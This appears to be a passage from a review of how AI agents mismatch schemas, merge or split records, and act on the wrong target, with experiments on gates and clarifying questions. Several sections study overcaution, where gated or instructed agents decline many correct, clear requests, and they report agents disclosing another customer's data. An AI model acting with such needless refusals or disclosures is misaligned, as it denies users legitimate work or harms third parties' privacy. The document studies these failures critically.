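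Those ten errors count equally in the score, but some would do more damage than others. A visit identifier refers to the same visit whichever table it comes from, and Wang and colleagues count that kind of match as correct. An agent asked to find patients who had waited too long after a transfer could use either identifier, but it would get every waiting time wrong if it confused the start with the end.

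The 91 percent figures can also overstate an agent's reliability. They measure how often the right field ranks first, but not how often a system finds a match for a field that has none, an error that can lead an agent to act on unrelated data. Most goals also use more than one field. If errors were independent, an agent with 91.5 percent accuracy per field would get four fields right only 70 percent of the time. Errors probably cluster in the hard schemas, so the true figure would be higher for some tasks and lower for others.

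### SINT-Flow and inherited errors

Systems like these match one given schema to another. SINT-Flow starts with a pile of tables and no documentation, and builds a new set of categories and fields that covers all of them. This is close to what an agent must do in an unfamiliar domain, although SINT-Flow stops before it moves any data or merges any records. It has five steps, each run by a language model:

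1. Table splitting assigns each column to a kind of thing, such as Show or Theater. A kind counts only if it has at least three columns.
2. Schema matching compares the split tables in pairs and groups columns that match directly or through another column. The model then reviews doubtful matches.
3. Table grouping puts tables about the same kind of thing together, such as those for Show and Event.
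4. Attribute merging picks one name for each group of columns.
5. Schema output removes duplicate fields and adds identifiers that link the kinds, such as a venue number for each event.

SINT-Flow runs each step three times and keeps the results most runs agree on, which can discard correct ones. In one of Korini's examples, a table lists movie screenings in parks, so the right kinds are Event, Movie and Park. Only one run found Park, and it also wrongly added Contact. The vote removed both. An agent using the resulting list could plan something for each event, but if told to inspect each park once, it would have no list of parks to work from.

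Korini built a benchmark of 10 tasks with 93 tables, on subjects such as volcanic eruptions, flights, paintings and used cars. Eight of the tasks involve two or three kinds of thing. The test ran GPT-5.2 and Qwen-3.6-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, with the steps in different orders. GPT-5.2 did best when it split each table first. Qwen did best when it matched all the columns first and split one combined table near the end. Both reached an F1 of 84 percent for mapping the original columns to the final fields. An order without a separate schema matching step reached only 76 percent.

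GPT-5.2's final schemas included every category they should have, but the model missed about one in ten categories in individual tables. Those misses caused 69 percent of its errors in assigning columns during table splitting. Another 25 percent came from ambiguous column names, and the remaining 6 percent from columns that belonged to two categories but that the model assigned to only one.

Later steps worked from these results. In table grouping, 65 percent of the errors came from the splitting step, mostly because the model could not group a kind it had never split out. The other 35 percent were failures of grouping itself, such as when the model didn't put Show and Event together because one is more general than the other. In the final mappings, 71 percent of the errors came from earlier steps, mainly table splitting and schema matching. The last step caused the other 29 percent by leaving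 out identifiers or keeping duplicate fields.

Working in steps still prevents more errors than it passes on. When Korini asked each model to do everything in a single prompt, the best F1 was 74 percent for GPT-5.2 and 72 percent for Qwen, at least ten points below the best sequences of steps.

The review in step 2 also helped, raising the F1 of GPT-5.2's intermediate mappings from 75 to 85 percent. But in a separate test with more tables, the reviewer confirmed matches less readily as the groups of columns grew, and it rejected more true ones. GPT-5.2's final F1 fell from 83 percent with 25 tables to 69 percent with 100. An agent matching a few hundred tables, which is not unusual in a large company, could do worse still.

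An agent also cannot rely on patterns in the data to find the right categories. Korini took 50 of the tables and looked for rules by which one column determines another, such as a theater's name determining its address. A manual search found 632 rules. A standard algorithm found 3,316 that held in the data, but most were meaningless, because in a small table many columns appear to determine others by chance.

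### Building categories first and acting later

When an agent builds its categories first and later uses them to decide how to spend money, much of the risk comes from the categories. Improving the last step before it spends may do little to reduce that risk. Kirlik and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. By default, their pipeline assigns each source table to one target table and looks for matches only there and in linked tables. This restriction raised accuracy by 30 points on MIMIC-III, where it excluded identically named columns, but lowered it by 52 points on a task where the right answers were spread across many tables.

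Claude Fable 5.2 then received the 26 percent of fields on which the restricted and unrestricted searches disagreed. When it saw only the candidates from the restricted search, average accuracy rose from 77 to 78 percent. When it saw both sets, accuracy reached 91 percent, because the candidates now included right answers that the restricted search had excluded. In 65 of the 816 cases with restricted candidates, the model replied that none of them fit.

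Choosing one setting per task wouldn't have been enough. In one billing dataset, the restricted search found the right field for a customer's home currency and the unrestricted search found the wrong one. For the invoice number in the same table, the results were reversed. This suggests that an agent should keep its alternatives for each field, together with the original columns, instead of saving only the schema it chose. SINT-Flow's last step shows that this can work. In Korini's example, the splitting step doesn't create a Theater table from one source because it has only two theater columns. By the last step, there is evidence from other tables that theaters matter, and the system still has the columns, so it creates the table then.

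An agent also doesn't need to recheck everything before it acts. The instruction about inactive accounts depends on only a handful of fields, so the agent could check whether different searches matched them differently and look for a definition of "inactive" in each system. A call to the stronger model cost Kirlik and colleagues about three cents, far less than losing a customer. But agreement between searches is weak evidence, because both can make the same mistake. In an average task, neither search put the right answer first for 8 percent of fields. Two searches would probably also agree on matching the two "inactive" fields.

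No agent in these studies acted on the finished schema, so the share of inherited errors that would reach a customer is unknown. Some would do no harm because the goal never uses the affected field. Others would cause new errors in the next step. For example, an agent that has matched home addresses with billing addresses will compare the wrong addresses when deciding which records belong to the same household, and it could merge the records of all families whose bills go to the same accountant.

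## Errors in deciding which records are the same thing

Once an agent has matched the fields in its data, it can compare the records. With a long list, it usually works in four steps. It picks out pairs of records that might describe the same thing (blocking), decides whether each pair matches, groups the matching records (clustering), and settles on one record to represent each group.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

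A list of a million customer records contains about 500 billion pairs. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a matching system from a team at Walmart and estimates that a language model costs about $450 per million pairs, or $225 million to compare every pair. In their system, a language model labels a sample of pairs, and a much smaller program is trained on those labels. The smaller program costs $12 per million pairs, so comparing every pair would still cost $6 million. If it compares each record with only the 20 most similar candidates, it judges at most 20 million pairs, which would cost $240.

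The simplest kind of blocking compares two records only if they agree exactly on certain fields, such as gender and year of birth. Binette and Steorts point out that this treats those fields as free of errors. If a clerk typed 1978 in one of a person's records and 1987 in the other, the agent will never compare the two records, even if the name, address and phone number are identical, and the person will stay on the list twice.

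Pavani and colleagues' system instead turns each record into an embedding and retrieves the records with the closest embeddings. This works well for abbreviations such as "J. Smith" for "John Smith", but less well for scanning errors such as "Heuslein" for "Hauslein". The system also makes little use of exact codes, so it may never pair two records that share an account number but are worded differently.

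In their tests, blocking lost few matches. On a dataset of music recordings, a single search index found 97.7 percent of the true pairs and missed 67. Adding indexes with different settings recovered 11 of those. On a dataset of five million records, a separate search for identical identifiers recovered seven more pairs.

### Weighing the evidence for a match

Most organizations use fixed rules to decide whether two records match, according to Binette and Steorts. The strictest rule requires every field to agree. Georgia, for example, required voter registrations to match driver or Social Security records exactly, so a typing error could put a registration on hold. A looser rule lets one or two fields differ, but it counts all fields equally, even though sharing a phone number is much stronger evidence of a match than sharing only a sex.

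The classic way to weigh the fields comes from a 1969 theory by Fellegi and Sunter. For each field, let m be the probability that it agrees when two records describe the same thing, and u the probability that it agrees when they describe different things. By Bayes' rule, seeing whether the field agrees changes the odds of a match:

new odds = old odds × P(result if same) / P(result if different)

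The ratio is m/u if the field agrees and (1 − m)/(1 − u) if it disagrees. If errors and coincidences in one field are independent of those in the others, the agent can multiply the ratios for all the fields. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each field a weight in bits:

weight of agreement = log₂(m / u)

weight of disagreement = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Each positive bit doubles the odds of a match, and each negative bit halves them.

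Suppose surnames agree in 95 percent of matching pairs and 1 percent of other pairs, while phone numbers agree in 90 percent of matching pairs and 0.1 percent of others. Two records have the same surname but different phone numbers. The surname adds log₂(0.95/0.01) = 6.57 bits, and the phone number adds log₂(0.1/0.999) = −3.32 bits. The total is 3.25 bits, which multiplies the odds of a match by about 9.5.

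Even with that evidence, the two records probably describe different people, because almost any two records picked at random do. If two files each list the same 1,000 people once, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs are matches, so the odds of a match start at about 1 in 1,000. The shared surname and differing phone numbers raise them to 9.5 in 1,000, a probability of just under 1 percent. In larger files the starting odds are lower, so the agent needs more evidence for each match.

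The next table shows how much the phone number matters when the surnames agree and the odds start at 1 in 1,000.

| Phone numbers | Weight of phone | Total weight | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | +9.81 | +16.38 | 98.8% |
| Missing from one record | 0 | +6.57 | 8.7% |
| Disagree | −3.32 | +3.25 | 0.9% |

A missing phone number usually counts as no evidence for or against a match, so a record without one looks about nine times as likely to match as a record with a different number.

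The weights can mislead an agent that applies averages to every pair. Binette and Steorts cite a study of MEDLINE, an index of medical papers, in which 15,980 papers had an author called "J. Lee". Agreement on that name should add far fewer bits than agreement on a rare one. The fields may also depend on each other. Married couples often share a surname and a phone number, so perhaps 5 percent of pairs of different people with the same surname share a phone number, instead of 0.1 percent. With that figure, the probability of a match when both fields agree drops from 98.8 to 63 percent.

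An agent that owes each person a grant could merge the records of a husband and wife and pay only one of them. If it owed each household a grant, the same merge would be correct. Pavani and colleagues give the example of two restaurants in a food court that share an address and a phone line. They argue that what counts as a match is a business decision, and that software can't infer it from the data without examples that no organization has. In their system, a language model drafts the matching rules, an expert corrects them, and the corrected rules guide how pairs of records are labeled.

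Newer matching programs use labeled pairs to learn how much each field should count, but no single type is best on every dataset. Pavani and colleagues trained three types on at most 10,000 records from each of six datasets, and two of the types each did best on three datasets. The best F1 ranged from 0.993 on a dataset of five million records to 0.541 on a set of academic references. An agent in an unfamiliar domain therefore can't assume that a matching program that worked well elsewhere will work there.

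Whatever the method, the agent then needs a threshold above which it accepts a match, and many systems send uncertain pairs to a person.

### How one link can join two cities

Pavani and colleagues use five restaurant records to show what can go wrong after matching. The task is to list each physical restaurant once.

| Name | Phone | Address | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakura Sushi | 503-0147 | 42 Oak St | Portland |
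| Sakura Sushi Bar | 503-0147 | 42 Oak St | Portland |
| Sakura Sushi | | | |
| Sakura Sushi | 206-9283 | 8 Elm Ave | Seattle |
| Sakura | 206-9283 | 8 Elm Ave | Seattle |

The third record contains only a name. In a shorter version of the example, the matcher scores it 0.91 against a Portland record and 0.88 against a Seattle record, and accepts both matches. It never compares the Portland and Seattle records with each other. The usual next step is to assume that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, which puts both restaurants into one group.

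The assumption is true of the restaurants themselves, but not of the matcher's judgments, which are only guesses. The record without a phone number or address scores well against the records from both cities because it contains nothing that could conflict with either. At least one of the two links must be wrong, and comparing the fuller records directly would have revealed the problem, since they disagree on phone number, address and city.

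One wrong link can create many false pairs. If it joins groups of *a* and *b* records, it creates *a* × *b* of them. If the third record really belongs to Portland, the link to Seattle joins a group of three to a group of two and creates six false pairs. A wrong link between two groups of 500 would create 250,000. A large group is also more likely to grow, because it has more records that another wrong link could attach to.

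An agent told to inspect each restaurant once would visit only one of these two. If the Seattle restaurant closed and someone told the agent to delete its listing, the agent could delete Portland's as well.

### Chaining on six benchmarks

Pavani and colleagues tested three ways of forming groups on six public datasets. The simplest method puts each record with its best-scoring neighbor and doesn't follow links any further. The second chains all the links, as in the restaurant example. The third, verified merge, checks groups against each other before combining them. The last three columns give pair-F1, the F1 computed over all pairs of records that a method puts in the same group.

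| Dataset | Records | Precision, best neighbor | Best neighbor | Chaining | Verified merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 864 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (academic references) | 1,879 | 0.986 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geographic settlements | 3,054 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| DBLP-Scholar (academic references) | 66,879 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz (music) | 193,750 | 0.509 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
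| NCV | 5,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Chaining cut pair-F1 from 0.667 to 0.002 on the five million records of NCV. Before chaining, the simple method had found nearly all the true pairs, but half the pairs it claimed were false. After chaining, only about one in a thousand claimed pairs was correct. An agent could not use that list to tell which things exist.

A well-tuned system might do better. The best matcher scored 0.993 on the same dataset in the earlier comparison, and Pavani and colleagues don't explain why the clustering test starts from 0.667. The collapse is best read as showing that chaining can make a poor set of links much worse.

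Chaining links can find many more true pairs when each thing has many records, as in Cora, where 1,879 records describe only 182 things, about ten records for each. The simple method's precision and F1 imply that it found about 19 percent of the true pairs. Chaining raised that to about 86 percent, because two records of the same paper may look different but both resemble a third. NCV has five million records for 3.5 million things, so most things have only one or two records and chaining has little to recover.

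Pavani and colleagues' results don't fit well with their conclusion that chaining is safe when the simple method's precision is above 0.9 and produces giant groups when it is below 0.5. On the geographic settlements, precision was 0.994, but chaining lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771. On DBLP-Scholar, precision was only 0.411, but F1 dropped modestly. The location of the false links probably matters as well as their number, since a false link between two large groups does far more harm than one between two single records.

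### What a verified merge can repair

Verified merge begins with the groups from the simple method. For each pair of groups connected by a link, it takes up to three typical records from each group and scores every pair of records across the two. If any pair scores below the threshold or breaks a fixed rule, the groups stay apart. With three or more connected groups, it checks every pair of groups separately to prevent chaining. In the restaurant example, it compares Portland with Seattle and doesn't merge them because their phone numbers differ.

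This method had the best or tied-for-best F1 on four of the six datasets. On NCV it avoided the damage from chaining but did no better than the simple method. On MusicBrainz it scored 0.277, about half the simple method's 0.540. The check uses the same matcher that produced the bad links, so if the matcher is poor, the check will be too.

Even when the check works, it doesn't establish which restaurant the name-only record describes. That record stays with Portland because 0.91 is slightly higher than 0.88. The method can also cause false splits. A single disagreement can block a merge, so a restaurant that has changed its phone number could stay on the list twice.

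### Why missed and false matches need different repairs

Pavani and colleagues argue that an agent can't fix either kind of error by adjusting the matcher's threshold. The matcher scores only the pairs that blocking proposes, so lowering the threshold won't recover a pair that blocking missed. Records with few filled fields cause the opposite problem, false matches. A threshold high enough to prevent these would also reject many true matches between fuller records.

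They recommend searching for candidates in several ways to reduce missed matches, as with the extra indexes and the search for identical identifiers. To reduce false matches, they raise the threshold for pairs that have few filled fields in common and add vetoes, such as a rule that two different phone numbers mean two different restaurants, whatever the matcher's score.

They measured these repairs by purity, roughly the share of records that belong with the majority of their group. On MusicBrainz, the stricter thresholds raised purity from 77.7 to 86.1 percent, and adding the vetoes raised it to 89.7 percent. On the restaurant data, the thresholds hardly helped, but the vetoes raised purity from 53.1 to 84.4 percent. On three other datasets, adding vetoes lowered purity by at most 0.3 points. A veto helps most when records of different things often have conflicting identifiers and records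 of the same thing rarely do.

The stages don't divide as neatly as Pavani and colleagues suggest. On Cora, the simple method missed about four-fifths of the true pairs, and chaining recovered most of those missed pairs using the same matcher's links. These matches were lost in clustering, so a wider search for candidates wouldn't have been the right fix. Fixing a missed match requires knowing whether the system never compared the two records, compared and rejected them, or had the necessary links but didn't follow them.

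As in the schema-matching studies, no agent acted on the results of these tests.

### Choosing one record for the group

After grouping the records, the agent has to decide what to believe about each thing, a step researchers call canonicalization. Another pair of voter records in Binette and Steorts has the same first and last name but different addresses and ages (54 and 56). If both describe one woman, an agent that wants to write to her has to choose an address. It could merge the records correctly and still send her letter, or her grant, to an old address.

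Sometimes there is no good way to choose between conflicting details. After El Salvador's civil war, a United Nations commission collected testimony about killings that had happened years earlier. Several witnesses could report the same victim and disagree about the details. An agent that kept only one date of death would discard the disagreement, which might be the best sign that the entry combined two victims.

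After a false merge, the chosen record may describe something that doesn't exist. A combined record might have the Portland restaurant's phone number and the Seattle restaurant's address, so an agent that calls to confirm a delivery would reach one restaurant and send the food to the other. Later records from either city could match the combined record and enlarge the group. If the agent has deleted the five original records, it will be hard to separate the two restaurants again. As with matched fields, it's safer to keep the originals and store the grouping separately.

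### Robodebt and employers with two names

Australia's Robodebt scheme may be a case of false splits that cost people money. It was an automated system that followed fixed rules, not an AI agent. Centrelink, the government's welfare program, compared the earnings people had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, Centrelink asked the person to explain and could then demand repayment. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, records that staff used to investigate about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The department expected to process about 783,000 in 2016–17.

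The system had to recognize when two names referred to the same employer. Its rules ignored small differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd", the Australian label for a private company. But Glenn's office heard concerns about debts that arose when people had declared their income correctly but used another name for the employer. Someone might have written "Maccas", the Australian nickname for McDonald's, or given a shop's trading name when the tax office had the company name.

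Glenn describes the system's failure to recognize the employer. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee heard from witnesses and read in written submissions that differing employer names had caused the system to count the same income twice. The privacy regulator also raised concerns about duplicated income. For example, if someone earned $8,000 at "Maccas" and declared all of it, the system could add another $8,000 under the company's name. If instructed to recover overpayments, it would then pursue someone who had received the right amount.

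Glenn was satisfied that the rules for matching records hadn't changed when the automated system began. Before then, a compliance officer could look up the business number or talk to the person, and find that two names belonged to the same employer. After the department automated the investigation, mistakes that staff would once have caught could become debts.

The evidence for double counting comes from complaints and testimony, which can't show how often it happened. About 20 percent of the people who received a first letter explained the discrepancy and owed nothing, but that figure is not an error rate for employer names, because their explanations also covered other problems, such as wrong employment dates.

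Robodebt's main fault was income averaging. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total. The system spread that total evenly across the year or the period of employment. A welfare rights group gave the Senate committee a simplified example with an income limit of 500 dollars per fortnight. Someone earns 5,000 dollars in one fortnight and nothing in the next two, so they qualify for two payments. Averaging turns this into about 1,667 dollars in each fortnight, which makes both payments look like debts.

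The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) cites a 2014 analysis by the department that ran the scheme, in which just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount. The government eventually reduced all averaged debts to zero.

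Averaging can assign income to the wrong fortnights even when the system has the right person, employer and yearly total, so it is a different kind of error from a false split. But a false split could lead to averaging. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, guidance for the agency's staff, explains that the agency used averaging when it found unexplained differences between a person's declared income and the tax data. An employer with two names could produce such a difference. Better name matching might have spared some people a debt, but anyone with irregular earnings and a real discrepancy would still have had their income averaged.

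## Errors in picking the target of an action

An agent can have a correct list of things and still act on the wrong one, as when a user asks it to email Alex about the launch and it writes to the wrong Alex. Suresh Babu and Indukuri call this an entity binding failure. Let t be the tool the agent uses, t\* the right tool, ê the entity it chooses, and e\* the entity the user meant. The agent has failed in this way when

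t = t\* and ê ≠ e\*

If an instruction mentions several things, the agent fails if it gets any one of them wrong, so an agent that sends the right Alex the wrong launch document has also failed. An agent that deletes a meeting it should have moved has made a different mistake, because it used the wrong tool. Some requests have no e\*. If someone says "delete the old launch plan" and there are three old launch plans, nothing in the request or the files singles out one of them, so the agent has to ask which one to delete.

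Ordinary tests can easily miss these failures. An email to the wrong Alex uses the right tool, has a valid address, and goes through without an error message.

### Right tools, wrong targets

Suresh Babu and Indukuri's 60 tasks cover email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. In each task, the agent gets an instruction, some tools, and a set of possible targets with details such as owners and dates. Most sets include decoys, such as a second Alex or a meeting with a similar title. The researchers ran every task with five models (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two Amazon Nova models) and six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, or 300 per method.

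Four of the methods required the agent to act. The other two used a gate, a check that allows an action only if the agent has enough evidence for its target.

| Method | Could decline | Completed the task | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | No | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Show only tools related to the request | No | 75.0% | 24.0% |
| Show only tools needed for the next step | No | 74.3% | 25.7% |
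| Retrieve possible targets first | No | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Gate | Yes | 31.7% | 0% |
| Gate, tool filter and recorded evidence | Yes | 26.0% | 0% |

No agent picked the wrong tool in any run. Retrieving possible targets first did not change the error rate, because an agent that retrieves two people called Alex still has to choose one.

Agents that acted directly chose the wrong target in 78 of 300 runs, and the errors came from a few kinds of task. The published rates imply that the agents chose wrongly in all 40 runs of calendar tasks in which the right event depended on timing, and in all 25 runs of tasks with no single right target. The other 13 errors involved people with similar names, or projects whose names appeared in several systems. The agents made no errors with near-duplicate records, document versions or similar customer accounts, although these sound at least as confusing.

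The 26 percent figure depends heavily on which tasks the researchers wrote. Without the tasks that had no right target, it falls to 19 percent (53 of 275 runs), and eight calendar tasks account for most of those failures. All five models failed these eight tasks. The models may share a weakness, but the answer key may also be debatable. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that people could disagree about when a request is clear enough to act on.

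### What the gate prevents and what it costs

For each thing that the tool needs, the gate collects the possible targets and gives each a score s from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request. It then takes the best one, ê, and compares it with the runner-up, e₂. The action goes ahead only if

s(ê) > τ and s(ê) − s(e₂) > δ

The threshold τ stops the agent from acting on a weak match, and the margin δ stops it from choosing between two strong matches with similar scores. Suppose τ is 0.7 and δ is 0.2. If Alex Chen on the launch team scores 0.85 and Alex Kumar in customer support scores 0.75, Chen passes the threshold but leads by only 0.10, so the agent asks which Alex the user means. If the user has been writing to Chen about the launch all morning, the scores might be 0.95 and 0.40, and the agent sends the email to Chen.

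In the experiment, the gate was a prompt instructing the model to compare the candidates and hold back if the evidence was too weak, with no numerical threshold. How much evidence the gate should require depends on how harmful mistakes are and how burdensome questions are. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a separate controller to choose between asking, searching and acting in *Agents' Last Doubt*.

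The gate prevented all the wrong actions, but it also stopped many correct ones. Without it, the agents completed 222 of 300 runs correctly and took a wrong action in the other 78. With it, they completed 95 runs and declined 205, including at least 127 that they got right without the gate. That trade is worthwhile when the action is deleting a customer's account, but not when it is opening a document.

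The gate did better than chance. If the agents had declined 205 runs at random, about 25 wrong actions would have remained. But the gate wasn't very selective, and the paper's figure of zero needless questions doesn't show this. Suresh Babu and Indukuri count a question as needless only when the task has one plausible target. Of the 205 declined runs, 25 had no right answer. In the other 180, the agent could in principle have worked out the right answer, yet none of these count as needless.

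However, the test ended as soon as an agent declined. In an office, the user would usually answer the agent's question and the agent would then finish the job, so 32 percent understates how much work a gated agent could do.

The comparison also mixes two changes, because the gated agents had a stricter rule and were the only ones allowed to decline. Much of the benefit may have come from the permission to decline. The experiment did not include an ungated agent that could ask a question at any time.

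### When an agent may act

Zhao and colleagues did test agents of that kind, which could act, look further or ask. They start by asking what entitles an agent to act. Someone who says "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation fits the description. Linguists call this assumption a presupposition, and listeners normally accept one unless something contradicts it. An agent may find such a contradiction in its search results.

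The look-or-ask standard applies to every claim that an action depends on. Before acting, the agent must either see that the claim is true or get the user's answer. It may instead act first and then tell the user about the doubt, but only if the user can still undo the action.

Whether an agent's observations settle a claim can be defined exactly. Let σ be the set of states of the world that fit the agent's observations, and φ the set of states in which the claim is true. The claim is settled if σ lies entirely within φ, refuted if the two sets don't overlap, and open otherwise. For example, the claim might be that exactly one reservation matches a search. If the search returns one reservation and a total count of one, every state in σ has one matching reservation, so the claim is settled. A total count of two refutes it. If the search returns only the first match and no count, σ contains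 some states with one matching reservation and others with two, so the claim is open.

With that last kind of search, the agent has to ask every time, even when there is only one Sophia Silva. This standard is stricter than a threshold because it applies however unlikely a second match is. An airline with very few duplicate names might reasonably prefer fixing an occasional mistake to questioning every customer.

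### Searches that list, count or hide a second match

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests like the flight cancellation to test agents. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record, and a tool for one irreversible action. Its instructions described only its role, such as travel assistant. The researchers varied whether one or two records fit the request and what the search returned. They ran 36 earlier agents and three of the newest Claude and GPT models available at the time, 80 times each in most conditions.

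The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent acted. In every row but the first, two records fit equally well.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| First of two matches | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| First match, with a note that there may be more | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| First match, from a tool whose description gives this limit | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
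| First match and a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that acts on one of two equally good matches will sometimes pick the right one by luck, so these rates measure how often the agent acted without justification, not how often it cancelled the wrong thing.

The earlier agents acted much less often when they saw both records than when they saw one record and a count of two. Most of them could report the count correctly when Zhao and colleagues asked for it separately, so they hadn't overlooked it. In those cases the agent's entity model contained two reservations, but the agent still treated the displayed one as the one the user meant.

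The outcome seems to depend on whether the agent opened the second record, which took one more call to the search tool. Earlier agents that opened it acted in 8 percent of runs, and those that didn't acted in 74 percent. This doesn't prove that opening the record prevents mistakes, because a cautious agent may be both more likely to open it and less likely to act. But the same pattern appeared within one model. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8 to 95 percent, and the share in which it acted fell from 95 to 3 percent. At high effort, it still acted almost every time there was only one record.

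Whenever a count showed that there was a second record, the newest models opened it, and then asked the user in nearly every case. They did this without a gate and still acted in at least 96 percent of runs with a single match. This suggests that the gate's serious drawback in the office test can be avoided. However, the flight requests were easier in one respect, because nothing in the records favored either match. The calendar tasks had a right answer that the models had to work out, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test the newest models on anything similar.

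An instruction can make earlier agents more careful, but it often makes them too cautious. Zhao and colleagues added a few sentences telling the agent not to choose for the user if several records fit. When the search returned a count of two, the share of runs in which earlier agents acted fell from 54 to 9 percent. Seven of the 36 agents used the instruction selectively and kept acting when there was one match. Another 16 mostly stopped acting, even on clear requests.

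The wording of the request matters too. In one version, the user named a unique record and then an ambiguous one, as in "cancel Daniel Okafor's flight, and Sophia Silva's too". Even though the search listed both Sophia Silva reservations, 29 of the 36 earlier agents went ahead with the ambiguous request in at least a third of runs. An agent working through a long list of jobs could have the same problem, although the test included only two jobs.

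### When the user's own list is wrong

Users can also be wrong about what exists. Zhao and colleagues added the sentence "There is only one" to the flight request when the search result included a count of two. Among the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on a single match, the false claim raised the rate of acting from 65 to 78 percent. The effect was much larger for GLM-4.7, which went from acting in 9 percent of runs to 95 percent, and from opening the second record in 79 percent to 5 percent.

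A different false claim had the opposite effect. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the search result gave a file count of one. Here, 27 earlier agents acted in 28 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent when the user said nothing about the contents, apparently because the claim gave them something to check.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check a claim about the record they are about to change, but accept a claim about any other record without checking it. The two sets of tasks also differ in subject and wording, so this is only one possible explanation. If it is right, a user who has forgotten about a duplicate account can pass that error on to the agent just by stating it. The newest models never acted on a false claim of either kind.

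### What no amount of care can fix

The second row of the table, where the search returned only the first of two matches, is the only one where the newest models did no better than the old ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is to be expected. If every lookup an agent is allowed to make returns the same results with the same probabilities whether one record matches or two, the agent will act without asking first equally often in both cases.

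The proof starts with the agent having seen the same instruction in both worlds. Its next move depends only on what it has seen, so each possible move has the same probability in both. If that move is a lookup, each possible result also has the same probability in both, so the agent again has the same information. The same reasoning applies to each later move until the agent acts or asks a question. The proof holds for any agent, however intelligent or cautious.

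If the lookups differ slightly, the agent can do slightly better. Its rates of acting in the two worlds can't differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the worlds in the probability of any set of histories. A history is everything the agent has seen and done before it acts or asks. For example, if an error message appears in 3 percent of histories when there are two records and never when there is one, and nothing else differs, the rates can differ by at most 3 percentage points.

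A second result applies to any check that uses the same information as the agent and could stop it from acting, such as a line in its prompt, a gate, or another model that reviews its plans. If the agent's lookups return the same results whether one record exists or two, the check reduces how often the agent acts by the same amount in both cases. For example, if an agent acts 80 percent of the time and is equally likely to pick either of two records, it acts on the wrong one 40 percent of the time. A rule that makes it act half as often lowers this to 20 percent, but also lowers the agent's useful work from 80 to 40 percent when only one record exists.

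The experiment came close to the theory, although the two worlds weren't quite identical because the records had different numbers and details. When the search returned only the first match, each of the 36 earlier agents acted at a rate within 12.5 points of its rate with one record. The extra instruction about not choosing for the user lowered the rate of acting by more than 20 points for 23 of them. Even with that instruction, each agent's rates with one record and with two were within nine points of each other.

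The gate in the office test has the same limit. Suppose the user means Alex Chen, but the contact search returns only Alex Kumar, with a score of 0.75. That is above the 0.7 threshold and there is no runner-up, so the gate lets the email through. Suresh Babu and Indukuri say the search should keep every plausible candidate. Their agents received all of them, so the zero percent error rate applies to agents that can see every possible target.

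Neither result applies once the agent has asked the user a question, because the answer is new information. The results also don't apply if someone gives the agent a better lookup.

### Two customers with the same name

The original lookup in Zhao and colleagues' retail test likewise hides matches by returning only the first account that fits a name and zip code, so agents often changed the wrong account when another matching customer came first. Even among the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 40.

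The agents' one clue was that the second customer's account contained none of the orders the user was asking about. But when earlier agents changed the wrong account, about seven times in ten they did so without first sending a message that questioned whether it was the right one.

The researchers then tried three other lookups. One returned every match. Another did too, but hid part of each street address. When several accounts matched, the last lookup, the street check, returned nothing until the agent supplied a street address. The server then compared this with the stored addresses and returned an account only if one matched. The table covers 13 earlier agents and a simulated customer who knows their own street.

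| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no second customer | n/a | n/a | n/a | 66.0% |
| Original, other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| Original, right customer first | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 65.0% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, address partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
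| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Listing every match helps the agent choose but causes a privacy problem. Agents usually opened both accounts to tell them apart, and in 30 percent of conversations they gave the user the other customer's details. Hiding the house number reduced these disclosures, but agents then often asked the user to choose between two street names, one of which was the other customer's.

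The street check avoided both problems, and the agents completed as many tasks as they did with only one customer. The newest models also made no wrong changes with it and completed 64 of 80 tasks, compared with 67 when there was no second customer. The lack of wrong changes follows from the design, since an honest user's street can never bring up the other account. The experiment therefore measured only whether agents could still do their work. Zhao and colleagues didn't test users who lie about their street or don't know it, and anyone who knew a customer's address could pass the check.

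Asking the user didn't always prevent the error. In this experiment, the newest models questioned whether they had the right account before 14 of their wrong changes. In ten of those cases, they couldn't have used the user's answer to tell the two accounts apart. The simulated user often had nothing more useful to say, because most of the original test instructions give the user only a name and a zip code.

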